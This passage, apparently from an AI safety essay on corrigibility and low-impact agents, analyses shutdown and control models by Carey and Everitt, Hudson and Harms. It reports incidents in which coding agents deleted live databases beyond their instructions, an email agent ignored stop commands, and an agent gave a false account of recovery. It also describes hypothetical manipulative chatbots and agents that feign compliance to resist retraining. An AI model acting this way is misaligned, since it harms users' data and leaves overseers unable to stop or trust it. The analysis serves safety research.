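The agent didn't defer here, so the case doesn't show what harm a deferential agent can do. The evidence that it disobeyed is fairly good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's admission that it had violated instructions is weaker evidence, since it also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, and he then restored it by hand.

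A limit on impact could still have protected the database from a disobedient agent. Masad announced that Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and improve its system for undoing changes. Both measures reduce the damage an agent can do whether or not it follows orders. He also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code.

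The case of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, is harder to classify. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said customers lost reservations and some couldn't find records for people who had come to collect their cars.

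The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but in practice gave it broad powers. The backups were on the same volume, and the most recent copy stored elsewhere was months old.

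The agent deleted the volume without being told to, and nobody had time to stop it. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the explanation the agent wrote afterwards, in which it cited two of its standing rules, one against guessing and one against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so the second rule didn't literally cover a call to a cloud provider, though the call clearly went against the rule's purpose. Business Today also reports that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources", which doesn't fit well with the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

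If a standing rule counts as an instruction, the agent disobeyed, so it failed to defer as well as to show restraint. But the agent didn't resist any attempt to correct it. An agent with no such rules could have done the same thing in nine seconds and still satisfied the narrow definition of corrigibility.

### When the human can't judge the plan

Asking for permission prevents harm only if the person who answers can tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose an agent often proposes to "remove duplicate resources". In 19 cases out of 20, the resources are duplicates, and removing them is worth 10. In the remaining case, the agent has mistaken the only copy for a duplicate, and removing it is worth −1,000.

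| | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| The human can tell the cases apart and refuses the bad one | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
| The human can't tell them apart and always refuses | 0 |
| The human can't tell them apart and always approves | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 |

If the human knew these odds, she would do best to refuse. But if she thinks the agent makes this mistake only once in 1,000 requests, she expects approval to be worth about 9 and always says yes. She then loses 40.5 on average, even though the agent asks, waits and does only what she approves. Unlike in the off-switch game, the agent learns nothing about the plan from her answer, because she approves whether or not it has made the mistake.

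The 2015 criteria forbid the agent to deceive its overseer, but an agent that misunderstands its own plan can still mislead her by accident. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If it had asked Crane whether it could delete a staging volume, he might well have said yes.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost his database in roughly this way in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop confused the system about what was real and what was safe to delete, so it erased the live system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent followed the state file, Terraform's record of what exists, and issued a "destroy" command. The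 file included the course website, so the command removed two and a half years of records and the backup snapshots. Amazon's support staff restored the data in about a day.

Tom's Hardware remarks that tools like Terraform are unforgiving when combined with "blind obedience". Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, mainly blames himself. He says he relied too much on the agent and explains how he let this happen, so on his account the weak point was the human check on the agent.

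### When the human gives a disastrous order

A human can also understand a plan and still make a terrible decision about it. In the running example of the off-switch game, waiting for a human who gets every decision wrong is worth −4. A robot in the original game would bypass her long before she became that unreliable. The assistant in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* waits for her approval however bad her judgment is. That makes its off-switch much more dependable, but it also acts on her bad approvals.

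The human may also give a harmful order on purpose. Hudson warns that people could use an update channel to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves "limited private interests". The game can't represent this problem, because its only measure of value is the utility of the human who holds the switch. If she profits from flooding her neighbors' valley, U_a is positive and a cooperative robot floods it. Hudson proposes choosing carefully which channels to designate, who may use them and which updates they may make, perhaps with the help of regulation or oversight bodies. A limit on impact would also protect the neighbors, unless she can switch it off.

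### When stopping does the damage

In the off-switch game, the robot hasn't started when the human makes her decision, so it is reasonable to value shutdown at zero. Suppose instead that an agent is halfway through moving a company's records to a new server when its overseer discovers a flaw in that server. Finishing the move would now mean a loss of 20, while stopping would leave the records in a mess and mean a loss of 30 to repair them. Her best choice is to let the agent finish. If she had known about the flaw before the agent started, she could have refused the move and lost nothing. The agent would have obeyed her at either point, but once it was halfway through, both of her options led to a loss.

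An agent could make this less likely by choosing methods that are safe to interrupt, but Hudson's transformation gives it no reason to. Hudson calls a corrigible goal *interruptible* if the chance of an interruption partway through an action never changes which actions are best, and proves that transformed goals have this property. An agent with such a goal therefore has no motive to avoid interruptions or to prepare for them.

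Suppose the agent can copy all the records before deleting the originals, or save time by moving them one by one. There is a 10% chance that someone will interrupt the agent.

| | If it finishes | If someone interrupts it | Average with a 10% chance of interruption | Value used by the transformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy first | 95 | 0 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Move one by one | 100 | −200 | 70 | 100 |

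The transformed agent values each method as if it would refuse the interruption, so it moves the records one by one, although copying them first is better on average. When ordered to stop, it obeys and leaves the records split between two servers. The designers can correct this by adding a penalty of, say, 10 to the original goal for using a method that is unsafe to interrupt, whether or not an interruption comes. Moving the records one by one is then worth 90, so the agent copies them first.

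In Nayebi's game with many rounds, shutdown can have a nonzero value. To discourage late shutdowns, Nayebi suggests multiplying that value by 1 − L, where L is the reading of the control meter and rises from 0 to 1 as humans lose control. If shutdown is worth 10, its value falls to 5 when L reaches 0.5, as intended. But if shutdown does damage and is worth −10, its value rises to −5, so the formula favors later shutdowns in just the cases where shutting down is harmful.

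### When the agent breaks the channel by accident

An agent can also cut off the update channel without meaning to. If someone tells it to free up memory, it might close an unfamiliar program that delivers stop orders. It isn't trying to avoid being stopped, so changing its incentives toward the channel won't help if it doesn't know what the program does.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a similar problem in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an AI agent she had connected to her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. PC Gamer reported that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens earlier parts of a long conversation so the model can continue working.

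If Yue is right, the agent lost her instruction by accident. But that loss doesn't explain why the agent also ignored repeated commands to stop, so deference seems to have failed too. Both failures are reasons to have a way of stopping an agent that doesn't depend on its memory, such as the switch on Yue's computer.

### Which property should come first?

A designer who wants both deference and low impact has to decide what happens when the two conflict. Suppose an overseer orders an agent to delete all customer records more than one year old. If deference comes first, the agent deletes them, which is a disaster if the overseer meant to type "ten years". If the impact limit comes first, the agent refuses, which is the wrong choice if the law requires the deletion.

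Putting the impact limit ahead of obedience is more dangerous when the order is to shut down. Suppose an agent is holding a floodgate closed, and the gate will open if the agent shuts down. Shutting down would have a large impact, so the agent keeps running. But its overseers may want to shut it down because it has a fault, and that fault may be in its estimate of what the gate will do.

The conflict becomes easier to manage if we distinguish orders to stop or change from orders to act. Narrow corrigibility covers only orders to stop or change, so it doesn't require the agent to carry out every task someone gives it. A designer can therefore put corrections first, the impact limit second and tasks last. The agent then refuses to delete the records and tells the overseer why. If she really means it, she can raise the limit, which is a modification that the agent has to accept, and repeat the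 order. (The designer has to make sure that the agent doesn't treat raising the limit as a high-impact action in itself, or it could refuse that too.)

The weights in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* follow roughly this order. Under this ranking, an agent holding a floodgate closed obeys a command to shut down, even though the valley will flood. To avoid that, the designers need a gate that stays closed without the agent.

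People who want to keep corrigibility and low impact separate can agree that a deferential agent could do harm in all these ways, but reply that corrigibility was never supposed to prevent this and that the low-impact requirement should limit the damage. This is a good answer to the agent that deletes records before anyone can stop it, and to the overseer who gives a disastrous order, provided the limit takes priority over the order. It is less convincing when the agent has misjudged its own impact. The PocketOS agent thought it was deleting something unimportant, so a penalty based on its own estimate might have been close to zero. Limiting an agent's effects also doesn't guarantee that it is safe to stop the agent halfway through a task, so a designer who includes both properties still has to plan for interruptions.

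### How often should the agent ask?

Designers can also combine the two properties by using impact to decide when the agent needs permission. The agent could ask before every action, ask only before actions above an impact threshold, or have a fixed cap on impact that it may never exceed.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of which have a large impact. One of the 20 would be a disaster, and the other 19 are useful. A person takes 30 seconds to check an action. A person who checks all 1,000 gets tired and misses the disaster 30% of the time, while a person who checks about 20 misses it 5% of the time. The agent fails to recognize 10% of its large-impact actions as large. These numbers are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on.

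| Rule | Checking time per day | Chance that the disaster goes ahead | Useful large actions blocked by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every action | 8 hours 20 minutes | 30% | 0 |
| Ask above a threshold | 9 minutes | 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5% | 0 |
| Fixed cap | None | 10% | About 17 of 19 |

Asking about everything takes more than a full working day and, in this example, is also the least safe of the three. The threshold is safer if the agent overlooks fewer than about 26% of its large actions. Above that, asking about everything is safer, even though the human is tired. If checking didn't tire people, asking every time would be safer than the threshold, and the only argument against it would be the time it takes.

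Waiting for permission can also do harm. If a river rises at night and the water agent needs approval to open a spillway, the town may flood while the agent's overseers sleep. An agent that asks only about actions above an impact threshold has the same problem with its most urgent decisions.

The threshold also has to apply to the agent's total impact. The agent that deletes 1,000 records a minute may delete them one at a time, so it would never exceed a threshold of 100 records per action. If it must ask permission once it has deleted 100 records in an hour, it stops after six seconds and can destroy at most 100 records without an answer, instead of 10,000.

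In the off-switch game, a robot that is wrongly certain of its plan bypasses the human. An impact threshold also covers this case, because the robot must ask before any large action, however certain it is.

Both the threshold and the cap are more reliable if something other than the agent enforces them. Techzine points out that safety rules in a prompt aren't enforceable controls. If PocketOS's access token had been unable to delete storage volumes, the agent's mistaken belief about the volume wouldn't have mattered. Such permissions are easy to set up, but they work only for actions designers can list in advance. A permission can block a delete command, but it is much harder to write one that prevents an agent from flooding a valley through hundreds of ordinary valve adjustments.

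A fixed cap on impact is the simplest rule to enforce, but it loses more work than any other rule because it blocks nearly all the useful large actions along with the disastrous ones. Overseers who can raise the cap for a particular job get most of that work back. If a second person must agree to raise it, the cap also protects against a single overseer who gives a disastrous order, but it delays drastic actions when they are urgent.

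## What must be added to obedience to rule that harm out?

An agent can stop on command every time and still leave its overseer worse off than if she had never switched it on. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) found that obedience rules this out, at least on average, only when combined with two other conditions. One concerns how well the human supervises the agent, and the other is a kind of restraint.

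### The shutdown problem

Their model has five main variables, in this order:

- **D₁** is the agent's first decision, which could include talking to the human or building other agents.
- **H** is the human's request. H = 0 means "shut down".
- **D₂** is the agent's second decision, which it makes after the request.
- **S** records whether the agent has shut down, along with any subagents it has built. S = 0 means that they all have.
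- **U** is how much the outcome is worth to the human.

D₂ and S are separate because an agent may choose to stop but fail to, for example if it has already built a machine that carries on without it. The model can also describe a long task if D₁ stands for everything the agent has done so far.

Unlike the off-switch game, this model doesn't assume that the human decides well or that the agent wants what she wants. A policy is *beneficial* if the expected value of U is at least zero, which is defined as the "neutral" level of utility. This is a weak requirement, since an agent that does nothing can meet it.

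### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, ensures that the human is vigilant, and is cautious. They define the three conditions as follows:

- **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, the agent and its subagents are certain to shut down. The "do" means that we insert the request ourselves, whether or not she would have made it. An agent that would ignore an order is therefore disobedient even if nobody ever gives one.
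- **Vigilance:** if E[U | o] < E[U_{S=0} | o], then H = 0. Here o is what the human observes, and U_{S=0} is what she would get if the agent shut down. She must ask for shutdown whenever she can expect it to be better than letting the agent go on.
- **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down leaves her, in expectation, no worse off than the neutral level.

The definition of vigilance uses expectations based on the true odds rather than the human's estimate of them. The human who underestimated how often the agent was wrong, and so approved every request to remove duplicate resources, was therefore not vigilant. If her estimate had been right, she could have been vigilant and still lost heavily on the rare bad request. Someone who always asks for shutdown is also vigilant, though she gets little use out of the agent.

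Whether an agent is cautious depends partly on the damage it does before anyone stops it. An agent that deletes 10,000 good records before the stop order arrives isn't cautious, unless its other work makes up for the loss.

### The chatbot example

The paper's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. A user is equally likely to value the conversation (l = 1) or to dislike it (l = 0). The chatbot can leave her alone (m = 0) or manipulate her (m = 1), which reverses her request. It then either continues (s = 1) or shuts down (s = 0). The equations are

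h = m ⊕ l

u = s × (2l − 1)

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, and shutting down is worth 0 to both.

| What the chatbot does | User values the conversation | User dislikes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone and obeys | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manipulates her and obeys | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
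| Leaves her alone and does the opposite of what she asks | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Manipulates her and does the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Never shuts down | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the first of these chatbots is shutdown instructable. The second is perfectly obedient, but it tricks users who dislike the conversation into asking for more. The fourth does as well as the first because its manipulation and its disobedience cancel out. All five are cautious, since shutting down is always worth 0 here.

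### Why the three conditions are enough

Proposition 6 of the paper states that every shutdown instructable agent is beneficial. The proof takes the different things that the human might observe and compares what she gets in each case with what shutdown would have given her:

1. In some cases, she can expect shutdown to be better than continuing. A vigilant human asks for it and an obedient agent complies, so she gets the value of shutdown.
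2. In all the other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. She gets at least the value of shutdown whether she lets the agent go on or stops it unnecessarily.
3. Averaging over all the cases, E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].
4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What the human observes | Probability | Continue | Shut down | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
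| All is well | 0.7 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| A serious fault | 0.2 | −50 | −10 | −10 |
| A minor fault | 0.1 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **11.5** |

The agent is cautious because shutting it down is worth 0.5 on average. The human gets 11.5 on average, although she loses something whenever there is a fault. The proposition guarantees only the average, not the result in any particular case.

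### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the chatbot has persuaded a lonely user to stop seeing her friends. If it shuts down now, she has nobody to talk to, which is worth −100. If it continues, she has only the chatbot, which is worth −90. A vigilant user doesn't ask for shutdown, because that would make things worse. The chatbot would obey her if she asked, but it has become what Carey and Everitt call "indispensable". The half-finished move to a flawed server had the same structure.

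The other two conditions fail in simpler ways. Suppose a chatbot gives a user bad financial advice, so that continuing is worth −50 to her and shutting down is worth 0.

| Missing condition | Continue | Shut down | What happens | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | −90 | −100 | She sees the problem but has no reason to ask | −90 |
| Vigilance | −50 | 0 | Nobody notices, so nobody asks | −50 |
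| Obedience | −50 | 0 | She asks, and the chatbot opens a new window and carries on | −50 |

Vigilance fails whether the chatbot hid its mistake or the user wasn't paying attention. Several conditions can also fail together. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes a corrigible assistant that does harm when both vigilance and caution are missing. Its human approves everything, and even shutting it down leaves her with utility below zero.

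An agent that lacks one of the conditions won't necessarily do harm. The chatbot that never shuts down, for example, does as much good as harm on average. But the designers of such an agent can't use the proof to rule harm out.

### Two conditions for control, one for harm

The chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks still always shuts down when she would want it to. Carey and Everitt call such an agent *shutdown aligned*. They prove, by nearly the same argument as before, that an agent that is both shutdown aligned and cautious is beneficial. This raises the question of why we should insist on obedience.

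Their answer is that the user might change her mind. Suppose she comes to care only about whether the chatbot does what she says. The manipulative chatbot is then worth −1 to her and shutting it down would be worth 0, so she would be better off without it, but it does the opposite of what she asks.

Turner, who also developed AUP, calls an agent *non-obstructive* if people with a range of different values could each do at least as well with it running as by shutting it down. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the human's values and behavior that doesn't make her less vigilant. They take this as support for Turner's view that non-obstruction is a reason to want corrigibility.

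That theorem does not involve caution. In the example, the chatbot that isolated its user is non-obstructive because −90 is better than −100. She controls it in the sense that it would follow her orders, but none of the orders available to her leads to a good outcome. Obedience and vigilance therefore give her control over the agent, and caution ensures that this control is worth having. This looks like the distinction between the narrow and broad definitions of corrigibility, though the paper presents all three conditions together as a variant of corrigibility.

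But caution also prevents some of the behavior that the narrow definition is meant to forbid. Soares and colleagues forbid an agent to manipulate its programmers, and a threat to make shutdown painful is an obvious way to manipulate them. An agent that arranges for a disaster to follow its own shutdown, which caution rules out, has resisted correction as surely as one that cuts the wire to the button.

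Carey and Everitt's conditions also rule out an agent that makes shutdown disastrous by accident, even though it hasn't resisted anyone. This is because they define their conditions by the agent's behavior and its consequences, while Soares and colleagues refer partly to what the agent is trying to do. A definition based on behavior is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to look inside the agent, but it can't distinguish an agent that makes shutdown disastrous on purpose from one that does so by accident.

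### Caution is not low impact

A cautious agent can make enormous changes, as long as stopping it leaves no expected loss. An agent can also be incautious after changing almost nothing. The invented examples below compare caution with a cap of 20 on an impact measure that counts physical changes:

| What the water agent has done so far | Value to the human if it stops now | Impact | Cautious? | Under the cap? |
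|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired a leaking pipe | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Wiped out a waterborne disease | 80 | 90 | Yes | No |
| Changed a password so that only the agent can run the town's pumps | −100 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Flooded the valley | −100 | 90 | No | No |

Caution gives the better answer in the second and third rows. The impact cap blocks a great benefit, and it allows an agent to make itself indispensable by changing one password. AUP might do better in the password case, since it penalizes an agent for gaining abilities, but only if one of the auxiliary goals depends on the pumps.

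However, designers don't know how to fill in the column of values to the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that both caution and vigilance depend on the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for instructions. Designers can calculate an impact penalty without knowing that function, and Carey and Everitt suggest AUP as one way to promote something close to caution.

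Only the last step of the proof uses caution, so we can work out how well an impact cap would replace it. Suppose a designer can guarantee only that shutdown leaves the human with an expected loss of at most K. The same argument then shows that, if the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant, her expected loss is at most K. If each unit of impact reduces her utility by at most one unit, a cap of 20 on total impact limits her expected loss to 20. But changing the password reduced her utility by 100 with an impact of only 2, or 50 per unit. At that rate, a cap of 20 guarantees only that she loses no more than 1,000. An impact cap is a good substitute for caution only if the measure gives a high score to everything that could hurt her badly.

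Low impact has an advantage when the human isn't vigilant. In the one-round model, caution limits only the harm that occurs if the agent stops. An agent about to open a dam's gates and flood a valley while its overseers sleep can therefore satisfy caution fully, because shutting it down now would do no damage. An impact cap prevents the flood even if everyone is asleep. Designers could recover some of this protection by requiring caution at every moment of a long task, since the flooded valley would count against the agent from then on. However, the agent would still have to predict the damage before opening the gates.

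Caution also has something like a baseline, its neutral level. Suppose a drought is about to cause the town a loss of 60, and the agent can reduce the loss to 40. The agent scores −40 and isn't beneficial if the neutral level is today's conditions, but it scores 20 and is beneficial if the neutral level is what would have happened without it. Designers of impact measures face the same choice between the starting state and inaction as the baseline.

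Caution rules out all the harm that obedience and vigilance still allow, but only if the designers can already judge outcomes as the human would. An impact limit rules out some of that harm, though how much is uncertain, and it still works when supervision lapses.

### Can designers ensure all three?

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference, the method of Soares and colleagues, can produce a weaker form of shutdown instructability, in which the agent obeys the requests it actually receives. The proof assumes that every policy available to the agent is already cautious. It also assumes that an indifferent agent won't undermine the human's vigilance or lose its own ability to shut down.

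*Causal indifference*, a later method, has the agent plan for both a world where the human asks for shutdown and one where she doesn't, while ignoring its own influence on which occurs. The agent therefore prepares to be shut down and avoids building subagents that would keep running afterward. This makes it fully obedient under weaker assumptions, but the proof still assumes that the best policy by the agent's objective is cautious and ensures vigilance. Neither method supplies the restraint, so the designers have to add it separately.

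Carey and Everitt propose letting the agent maximize any reward subject to all three conditions. This works by definition if some policy meets the conditions. But an agent can't check two of them without the human's utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that an algorithm that needs this function would be unsatisfactory. A corrigible system is supposed to be safe even when its designers get the utility function wrong.

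They suggest partial substitutes for vigilance, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan or an agent trained to explain the consequences of its own plans. They expect some existing methods to fall short because vigilance has to hold with probability one.

Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, though it doesn't depend on human values. Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and useless for one that has handed its work to other agents. Ideally, on their account, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand back control.

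### What the guarantee leaves out

Whether an agent is shutdown instructable depends on the particular human and how the two interact. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive adult but not with a tired one, so a developer can't issue one certification that covers every user.

The conditions also allow some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human lets it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation. Soares and colleagues' criteria would forbid the manipulation, so shutdown instructability is weaker than the narrow definition on manipulation, though stronger on caution.

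The guarantee covers a single decision about shutdown, but not requests to change the agent's goal, which narrow corrigibility also includes. U belongs to the person in charge, so an agent that floods the neighbors' valley for her profit can meet all three conditions. Carey and Everitt recommend further constraints against harmful requests.

The most practical difficulty is that someone has to supervise the agent constantly. A shutdown-aligned agent avoids this by working out for itself when to stop, but then its safety depends on its own judgment of what the human wants. That judgment had often failed in the previous section's worst cases.

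Carey returned to the result in his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024). He writes that the field still needs a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and especially of how to give an AI system an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know. The thesis covers shutdown and *impact incentives* in separate chapters. An impact incentive is an agent's tendency to influence some part of the world, either as a means to its goal or only as a side effect.

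Carey also notes that his tools can show from a diagram of causes and effects whether an agent could have a certain incentive, but not how strong it is. Caution and vigilance depend on amounts, such as the difference between −90 and −100. The thesis contains no experiments on AI systems.

Existing tests could measure part of what the theorem requires. Biyani and colleagues inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, whether or not a real user would have made them, which is very close to setting H = 0 by intervention. Their results are therefore estimates of obedience, though a finite number of tests can't establish the probability of one that the definition requires. To estimate caution, researchers could stop agents at random points and ask the people affected how much they would lose if nobody finished the job. Vigilance would be harder to measure because the test would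 have to include the human supervisors as well as the agent.

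## Does low impact follow from deference after all?

Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires caution as well as obedience, and neither of the methods they studied provides that caution. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who developed his proposal independently, doesn't think designers need to add restraint separately. In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) describes corrigibility as a single, simple property that produces obedience, conservatism, transparency, low impact and a willingness to accept shutdown and modification. He calls the proposal CAST, short for "corrigibility as singular target", because he wants corrigibility to be an AI's only top-level goal.

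### From correctability to restraint

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose a program of experiments on this idea. Their corrigible agent treats itself as a flawed tool and concentrates on empowering its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, to fix its flaws and mistakes. We can lay out the route from there to low impact in four steps:

1. The agent may have flaws that it can't see.
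2. Any of its actions may therefore be a mistake, including those that look good to it.
3. The principal can correct a mistake only if he can notice it and undo it.
4. An agent that wants its principal to be able to correct its mistakes therefore avoids changes that he couldn't notice or undo, unless he has knowingly asked for them.

An agent that reasons this way doesn't flood a valley while its overseers sleep, even without a penalty for flooding, because they couldn't correct the mistake afterwards.

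In one of Potham and Harms's examples, the agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal left it that way on purpose.

| | He wanted it open | He wanted it closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent closes the door** | He can open it again and let the food warm up later | Nothing to correct |
| **Agent leaves it open** | Nothing to correct | The food may spoil, and he can't undo that |

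The agent closes the door. It also tells the principal, in case he had a reason that won't wait.

Harms's agent compares the two possible mistakes and risks the one that the principal could still fix. It doesn't try to work out which column it is in, even though the open door is some evidence that the principal wants it open. A robot in the off-switch game would take that evidence into account.

Harms illustrates the same difference with numbers. An action has a 60% chance of being worth 100 to the principal and a 40% chance of being an irreversible mistake worth −100. The opportunity will pass before the agent can ask. Acting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average, so an agent that tries to satisfy the principal's preferences acts. Harms's agent does nothing, unless the principal had already ordered the action and confirmed that he understood the risk. The principal gives up an average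 of 20 each time the agent does nothing.

It also differs from impact regularization. Under AUP, the agent would compare closing the refrigerator door with doing nothing. Doing nothing has no penalty, but closing the door keeps the food fresh, which changes what the agent could achieve later. The penalty therefore favors letting the food spoil, whereas Harms's agent acts to prevent a loss it didn't cause.

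An agent like that could easily become a nuisance. In one of Harms's stories, the principal complains that it keeps bothering him with trivial things, such as a candle it has blown out. Harms limits the meddling by having the agent stick to local matters. When it considers that people all over the world are dying, it mentions this to the principal but doesn't set out to save them, because he couldn't easily correct a project on that scale.

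### The dictionary example

Harms's example of low impact itself is less convincing. An agent that is learning English takes a dictionary from a shelf, reads it, and puts it back where it was. Potham and Harms concede that it isn't obvious how returning the book affects the principal's ability to give corrections. They say the agent returns it because it is "naturally conservative" and tries to limit unexpected side effects. But conservatism is one of the properties that the central disposition should generate, so they assume part of what they need to derive.

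We could try to derive low impact from deference by arguing that side effects make oversight harder. A principal who keeps finding his things in new places has to work out what the agent did and why. One misplaced book hardly matters, but among a thousand small unexplained changes he could miss an important one. However, this argument supports keeping good records as much as it supports low impact. If the agent kept a searchable log of every book it moved, it could leave the books anywhere without making oversight harder.

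### Harm that leaves the overseers in control

The argument works best for changes that impair correction. It is harder to apply to a large harm that leaves the overseers fully in control of the agent.

| Large change | Can the principal still correct the agent? | Can he undo the change? | What Harms's agent would probably do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a valley overnight without asking | Yes | No | Hold back and ask |
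| Reorganizing all of a company's files, with a full backup | Yes | Yes | Go ahead, if that is the task |
| Flooding the neighbors' valley on the order of a principal who knows the consequences | Yes | No | Warn him, then obey |

Harms's concept gives more protection than the narrow definition in the case of the overnight flood. His agent holds back even though the flood wouldn't affect anyone's ability to switch it off.

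A measure that counts physical or digital changes would heavily penalize reorganizing the files. Harms thinks a corrigible agent needn't be cautious when a failure is fixable, so his concept restricts irreversible changes much more than large ones.

The neighbors get no reliable protection. In a similar story by Harms, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns him that he couldn't reverse the decision and suggests disabling the man instead. The principal insists, and the agent kills the burglar. On Harms's view, a corrigible agent has to make sure that any irrecoverable disaster it causes results from an informed decision by its principal, but it isn't responsible for preventing disasters. Low impact is then a default that the principal can switch off.

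Harms counts this among the downsides. *0. CAST* warns that corrigible AI is "extremely vulnerable to misuse" and that a superintelligent system should be corrigible only to wise representatives. Potham and Harms also call for technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such limits can't come from deference to the principal, because they must hold even when the principal orders those actions. Even if most restraint follows from corrigibility, their plan needs a separate safeguard against harmful commands.

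Deference can also allow slow harm. In another story, the principal stops exercising because the agent does all his manual work. He wants every chore done and could tell the agent to stop at any time. But the agent thinks about one task at a time, and it doesn't mention the pattern until his health and happiness have suffered.

### What does "correct" cover?

People who favor separation can object to the third step of the argument. Soares and colleagues protect the programmers' ability to correct *the agent*, while Harms also protects their ability to undo *what the agent has done*. Low impact follows only because of this addition. On this reply, Harms has included much of low impact in the meaning of "correct" rather than deriving it from deference.

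Harms defends the wider meaning. He argues that if people could correct the structure of an agent's mind but not its actions, the agent wouldn't be obedient, conservative or slow enough. He even treats ordinary commands as corrections, so that a principal who asks for pictures of cats is correcting the agent's mistake of not drawing any.

The narrow definition already includes some correction of actions, since an order to stop corrects an action that is under way. But that order applies only to what the agent does next. If the overseers order the agent to stop flooding the valley when it is half full, and the agent stops, it has obeyed them even if nobody can restore the half under water. So we can accept that corrigibility covers actions without requiring every action to be reversible.

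A commenter on Harms's stories raised a related objection. The commenter saw why each behavior was useful, but not why they all belonged to one concept. The commenter thought of corrigibility as a modifier that designers could apply to many goals, such as making paperclips or diamonds. Harms replied that an agent can always be more corrigible, for example by using spare time to look for its own flaws, so an agent that spends that time making paperclips is only "semi-corrigible". The commenter preferred to call that agent corrigible and to treat writing useful self-critiques as a separate property.

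Harms then restated his thesis in the commenter's terms. He wrote that there is a relatively simple goal that would give rise to properties like corrigibility and obedience, and that training an agent to have only this goal is possible and significantly safer than the alternatives. This version doesn't depend on how we define corrigibility. Narrow corrigibility and low impact could be two different properties that both result from this goal, and designers would have to decide whether to train for the goal or for the two properties.

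Harms gives two arguments for training the cause of these properties rather than each property. He compares building corrigibility one property at a time to making an animal by crafting each organ separately. If the half-finished animals keep turning out dead, that is little evidence about whether a whole one would live. He also thinks the first property could make the others harder to train. An agent that maximizes its own shutdownability would resist later training against manipulation, because the training might interfere with that goal. It would pretend not to be manipulative until it could safely stop.

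This second argument is a good reason not to have an agent maximize shutdownability over the long run, but it doesn't apply to every modular design. Hudson's transformed agent gets the same bonus for accepting any update through the designated channel, including one that adds an impact penalty. If the transformation works as stated in the theorem, designers could add such a penalty later without the agent resisting.

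### Harms's later doubts

Harms also proposed a formula for the property he had in mind, and in November 2025 he reported that it has a disastrous flaw. The formula rewards an AI for giving its principal power. Power here means how much better things turn out, by some set of values, when the principal's action expresses those values than when it expresses another set drawn at random. In simplified form,

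power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

where v and v′ are sets of values drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The function f describes how the AI responds. Its first input is the values that the principal really has, its second is the values that his action reveals, and its output is the resulting world. Harms included the subtracted term as a baseline, to define what it means to have zero power.

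The AI can raise its score by making the subtracted term as low as possible. Suppose the principal is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that the right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and a ruined world −10.

| AI's policy | v and v′ are the same | v and v′ differ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the drink that his action asks for | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Do this only if his action *doesn't* match his values, and otherwise ruin the world | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

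The second policy scores much higher. In real life, people who want tea usually ask for tea, so the AI would ruin the world. Harms considered dropping the subtracted term, but without it, an AI unsure what its principal's words meant might gather power until it knew.

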